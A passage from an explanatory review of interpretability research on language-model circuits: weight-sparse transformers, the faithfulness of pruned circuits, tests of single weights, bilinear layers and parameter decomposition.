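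The developer inspected features from a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature. Many of the features and connections made sense, but the developer doubted that they gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of a standard transcoder, and expected obvious gains only with fewer than 20 connections per feature. One obstacle is that dictionaries split broad concepts into narrow ones. A feature that could have had a single connection from "animal" may instead need separate ones from "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and hundreds of others. Another obstacle is memory, because the mask needs an entry for every possible connection.

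The mask also doesn't solve some of the earlier problems. The sparse pass still takes its attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model, so it doesn't explain them. Penalising connections doesn't remove the incentive to skip steps that *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found in CLTs, and might even strengthen it if the shortcut needs fewer connections than the real circuit.

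### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformer language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. This limits the number of nonzero weights directly instead of through a penalty. The limit tightens over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A milder limit on activations keeps about a quarter of them nonzero at many points in the network.

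This constraint gives meaning to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels. Rotating the stream and its matrices together makes no difference to an ordinary transformer, but in a weight-sparse one it would turn most of the zero weights into nonzero ones. Training therefore favours arrangements in which single channels carry useful information.

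Weight sparsity also makes most virtual weights exactly zero. Suppose one neuron writes to 4 of 2,048 channels and a later neuron reads from 4. If the channels were chosen at random, the two neurons would have a channel in common in only about 1 case in 130. Otherwise their virtual weight is exactly zero, which almost never happens in a dense model.

To find out which of the remaining weights perform a task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tests in which the model must choose between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to residual channels) that could still do it. The search minimises the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes, with every deleted node fixed at its average activation over the training data. At the same task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth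 as many edges as those in a dense model that predicts code equally well.

One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One detects that it is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without data from the task.

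Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, and understanding it let researchers predict the model's mistakes. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a second head applies a threshold to the average. If the threshold were 0.15, a nested list with 2 open brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2, and the model would correctly close two brackets. If the list grew to 20 tokens, the average would fall to 0.1 and the model would close only one. The real model made this mistake on long lists, even without pruning. Adding an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made it close too many brackets.

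leogao (2025), in a forum summary also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describes the circuits as "global rather than datapoint dependent". The nonzero weights are certainly global, since they are the model's own parameters. Each circuit is global in a narrower sense. The same nodes stay in place for every prompt in one task, whereas an attribution graph changes from prompt to prompt. Gao and colleagues found that some nodes, but not all, kept the same meaning across the whole training distribution. They also thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

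For a fixed total number of parameters, making fewer weights nonzero shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues hadn't managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

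### Readable circuits that the full model doesn't use

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two language tasks, but on a third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked sensible, but Drori found four kinds of discrepancy when comparing them with the unpruned models.

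The first came from a task that no model trained on English should have a circuit for. The original task was to finish sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori changed the correct answer to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. Although the original task needed only about 10 nodes, a small circuit with a low loss evidently doesn't have to correspond to anything the model had learned to do.

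In a circuit for the sensible task, pruning removed the mechanism that directs one head's attention. The head attends strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the circuit, where it works only because the remaining nodes carry almost no signal except at names. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the full model finds the name.

Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was active on male names in the full model, but after pruning it responded to female names, with the opposite sign. Another distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model. The weights between the remaining nodes hadn't changed, but the nodes' inputs had, because pruning had replaced everything else with constants.

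The most direct evidence was that many pruned circuits behaved differently from the full model. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the pronoun refers to the first name. All the examples used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. Only the first rule works when both names have the same gender. On those sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it can't have been relying only on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

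Drori's replication set deleted nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values. Drori later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, though the pronoun task would have needed about 100 more nodes. The results therefore don't show how often the OpenAI circuits have the same faults. Gao and colleagues did check that deleting a circuit's nodes damages the full model's performance, but a node can be necessary to the full model and still have a different role there than in the circuit. They acknowledge that their circuits fail causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs.

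Normalisation can inflate a small circuit's performance. Deleting nodes reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation step divides by a smaller number and magnifies the remaining signal. When Drori froze the denominators at the full model's values, circuits became much larger. Freezing improved behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but made it worse in another, so it isn't a complete remedy.

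Drori criticizes the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. A weight in the sparse model has the same value whether or not a circuit includes it, but it is harder to work out what that weight does when the rest of the model is running.

### When a single weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights on text like the models' training data, without first choosing a task. They set one MLP weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and gave the most affected passages to another language model, which wrote a short Python rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

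They then checked the rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies. If L₀ is the original loss, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L_rule the loss with the weight restored in those places,

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3404, and restoring it only where the rule applies brings the loss down to 2.3401. The rule recovers 75% of the effect. A rule that applied everywhere would recover all of it, so the test also restores the weight only where the rule does not apply, which should recover 25% or less. Rules that cover more than half of all tokens fail automatically. A weight counts as robustly interpretable if its rule reliably reaches these levels on new text.

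| Model | Robustly interpretable nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

This evidence for weight-sparse training doesn't depend on pruned circuits. The comparison between Drori's two models is particularly useful because they have the same architecture and training data. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the percentages considerably, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

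Even so, most nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test. Among those with larger effects on the loss, about a quarter passed. Some of the weights that failed may have a role that the rules can't express, since the rules are based on nearby tokens and can't easily describe meaning or anything that depends on a long passage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that their rules describe *when* a weight matters, not what it computes. The new text also came from the same distribution as the old, so the test doesn't show that a rule would hold on unfamiliar inputs, as a global explanation should.

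### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer is an MLP layer without the nonlinearity that switches neurons on and off. Each hidden unit multiplies two weighted sums of the input, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of these products. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim list the 2024 analysis of bilinear layers by Pearce and colleagues among the methods that extract circuits by examining weight matrices.

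The multiplication expands into terms that anyone can read off. For a unit that multiplies x₁ + 2x₂ by 3x₁ + x₂,

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

The coefficients 3, 7 and 2 hold for every input, and finding them requires no data. In general, each output of the layer has one coefficient for every pair of inputs. If the inputs are features, the coefficient gives the strength with which two features together promote that output. (If the model normalises the layer's input, the coefficients stay the same but a denominator scales the result.)

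These coefficients are global weights for pairs of features, like those in the expansion of an attention score. They don't reduce to one weight per feature. In the example, a small rise in x₁ changes the output by 6x₁ + 7x₂ times that rise, so the effect of x₁ depends on both inputs.

A bilinear layer can represent some combinations more directly than a transcoder can. A bilinear unit can replace a "6+9" lookup feature by multiplying the features for the two final digits instead of adding them and applying a threshold. The same layer can then detect any sum ending in 5 by taking a weighted sum of ten such products, one for each pair of final digits that produces a final 5.

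A bilinear layer's coefficients are exact, but they aren't necessarily few or useful. With 10,000 features, there are about 50 million pairs for each output. If the features overlap in the residual stream, nearly all of those pairs will have a nonzero coefficient, including pairs that never occur together. So a bilinear layer solves the problem of the changing multiplier, but researchers still have to separate the real interactions from interference.

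### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition leaves the model unchanged and divides its weights into new pieces. The first version, *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), represented a network as a sum of components. Each component could involve every parameter, so storing one took as much memory as storing the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from the same year, uses smaller pieces called subcomponents. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended it to a complete small language model. They call the new method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

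VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of products of two vectors:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + U₃V₃ᵀ + …

Each term in the sum is one subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the input with V and multiplies U by the result. If V is (1, 0) and U is (0, 2), the subcomponent turns the input (3, 5) into (0, 6) and the input (0, 5) into (0, 0). A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so they can describe operations on features in superposition. A remainder term makes up any difference between the sum and W.

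Many such sums would reproduce the matrix, so training has to pick out a useful one. It penalises the number of subcomponents the model needs on each input. It also requires that removing any combination of the others, partly or completely, leaves the model's output nearly the same.

Removing every subcomponent judged unneeded at once would be too weak a test, because their effects can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 4 to a token's score and another subtracts 4, removing both changes nothing, so both would seem irrelevant, but removing only the first lowers the score by 4. The stochastic method therefore removes random combinations. Random removal can still miss a problem when there are many small effects. If 50 subcomponents each add 1 to a score and 50 each subtract 1, removing each with probability one half typically changes the score by about 5, while an adversary that removes only the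 50 positive ones lowers it by 50.

VPD uses such an adversary, which searches for the combination that does the most damage. *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which announced the method, reports that this seemed important for finding the subcomponents that affect the output. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher on parameter decomposition suggests using an adversary for pruned circuits too, where deleting a well-chosen set of nodes can produce almost any answer. The adversary needs limits, or it could break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the researcher's team makes it choose one pattern of removals for a whole batch of inputs.

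Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They found the subcomponents about as interpretable as transcoder features and less prone to splitting one concept into many. VPD also gave a better trade-off between the number of active subcomponents and output accuracy under the standard training objectives. It decomposes attention layers as well as MLPs, and many of the attention subcomponents span several heads. For example, a subcomponent of the query matrix and another of the key matrix jointly detect "it" with a verb such as "is". The researchers also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing subcomponents by hand, which is some evidence that the subcomponents correspond to parts of the model's real computation.

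Each subcomponent is global in the sense that it is a fixed piece of the model's parameters, with a U and V that don't depend on the prompt, but which subcomponents matter varies between prompts. A subcomponent may have no effect because the input has nothing along V or because a later neuron is off. A full description would therefore need a list of subcomponents and an account of when the model uses each one. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that explanations of single prompts will combine into such an account, since each explanation must still hold when any combination of the other subcomponents is removed.

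Some circuits may be hard to separate with this method because it relies on different inputs needing different pieces. In a comment on the announcement, one of its authors accepts that VPD would have difficulty separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

Decomposing the parameters does not remove interference either. If one subcomponent writes along U and a later one reads along V, the virtual weight between them is V · U, and Turner and colleagues expect these weights to show the same sort of interference as those between tokens and features. VPD penalizes the number of subcomponents an input needs, but does not directly limit the number of connections between them.

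### What carries over to an ordinary model

The four approaches change different things, and this largely determines what each can say about a language model that nobody trained to be readable.

| Approach | What it changes | Fixed on every input | Varies with the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsely connected CLT | The replacement model | The mask and surviving virtual weights | Active features, attention patterns |
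| Weight-sparse transformer | The language model | The few nonzero parameters | Active nodes, attention patterns |
| Bilinear MLP | The form of the model's MLP layers | One coefficient per pair of inputs and output | The products of the inputs |
| Parameter decomposition | The unit of description | The subcomponents | Which subcomponents matter |

VPD has the most direct claim to describing the connections of an existing dense model, because its subcomponents add up to that model's parameters. The evidence so far comes from a model that is very small by current standards. Sparsely connected CLTs also describe an existing model, but their weights belong to a replacement model, so they would need the same intervention tests as an ordinary transcoder's weights.

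The exact coefficients of a bilinear layer don't apply to a standard MLP. Many current language models use gated layers, which also multiply two weighted sums but pass one of them through a nonlinear function first. Because of that function, no fixed table of pairs reproduces the layer's output on every input.

Findings from weight-sparse transformers transfer to dense models only if the dense models work in similar ways. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model's bracket counter also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that the dense models may count brackets by a similar method. Single weights don't seem to be as readable in dense models, given the low rates for the two dense models in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test.

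To make the connection between a sparse model and a dense one explicit, Gao and colleagues tried training the sparse model alongside a fixed dense model. At each layer, a pair of maps called a bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalises both translation errors and changes in the output when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

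They then changed one channel in the sparse model, translated the change through the bridge, and added it to the dense model. Changing the channel for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the probability of a colon rose less steeply. These tests suggest that a sparse model's channels can correspond to information in a dense one, but they don't establish that the dense model connects that information by the same weights.
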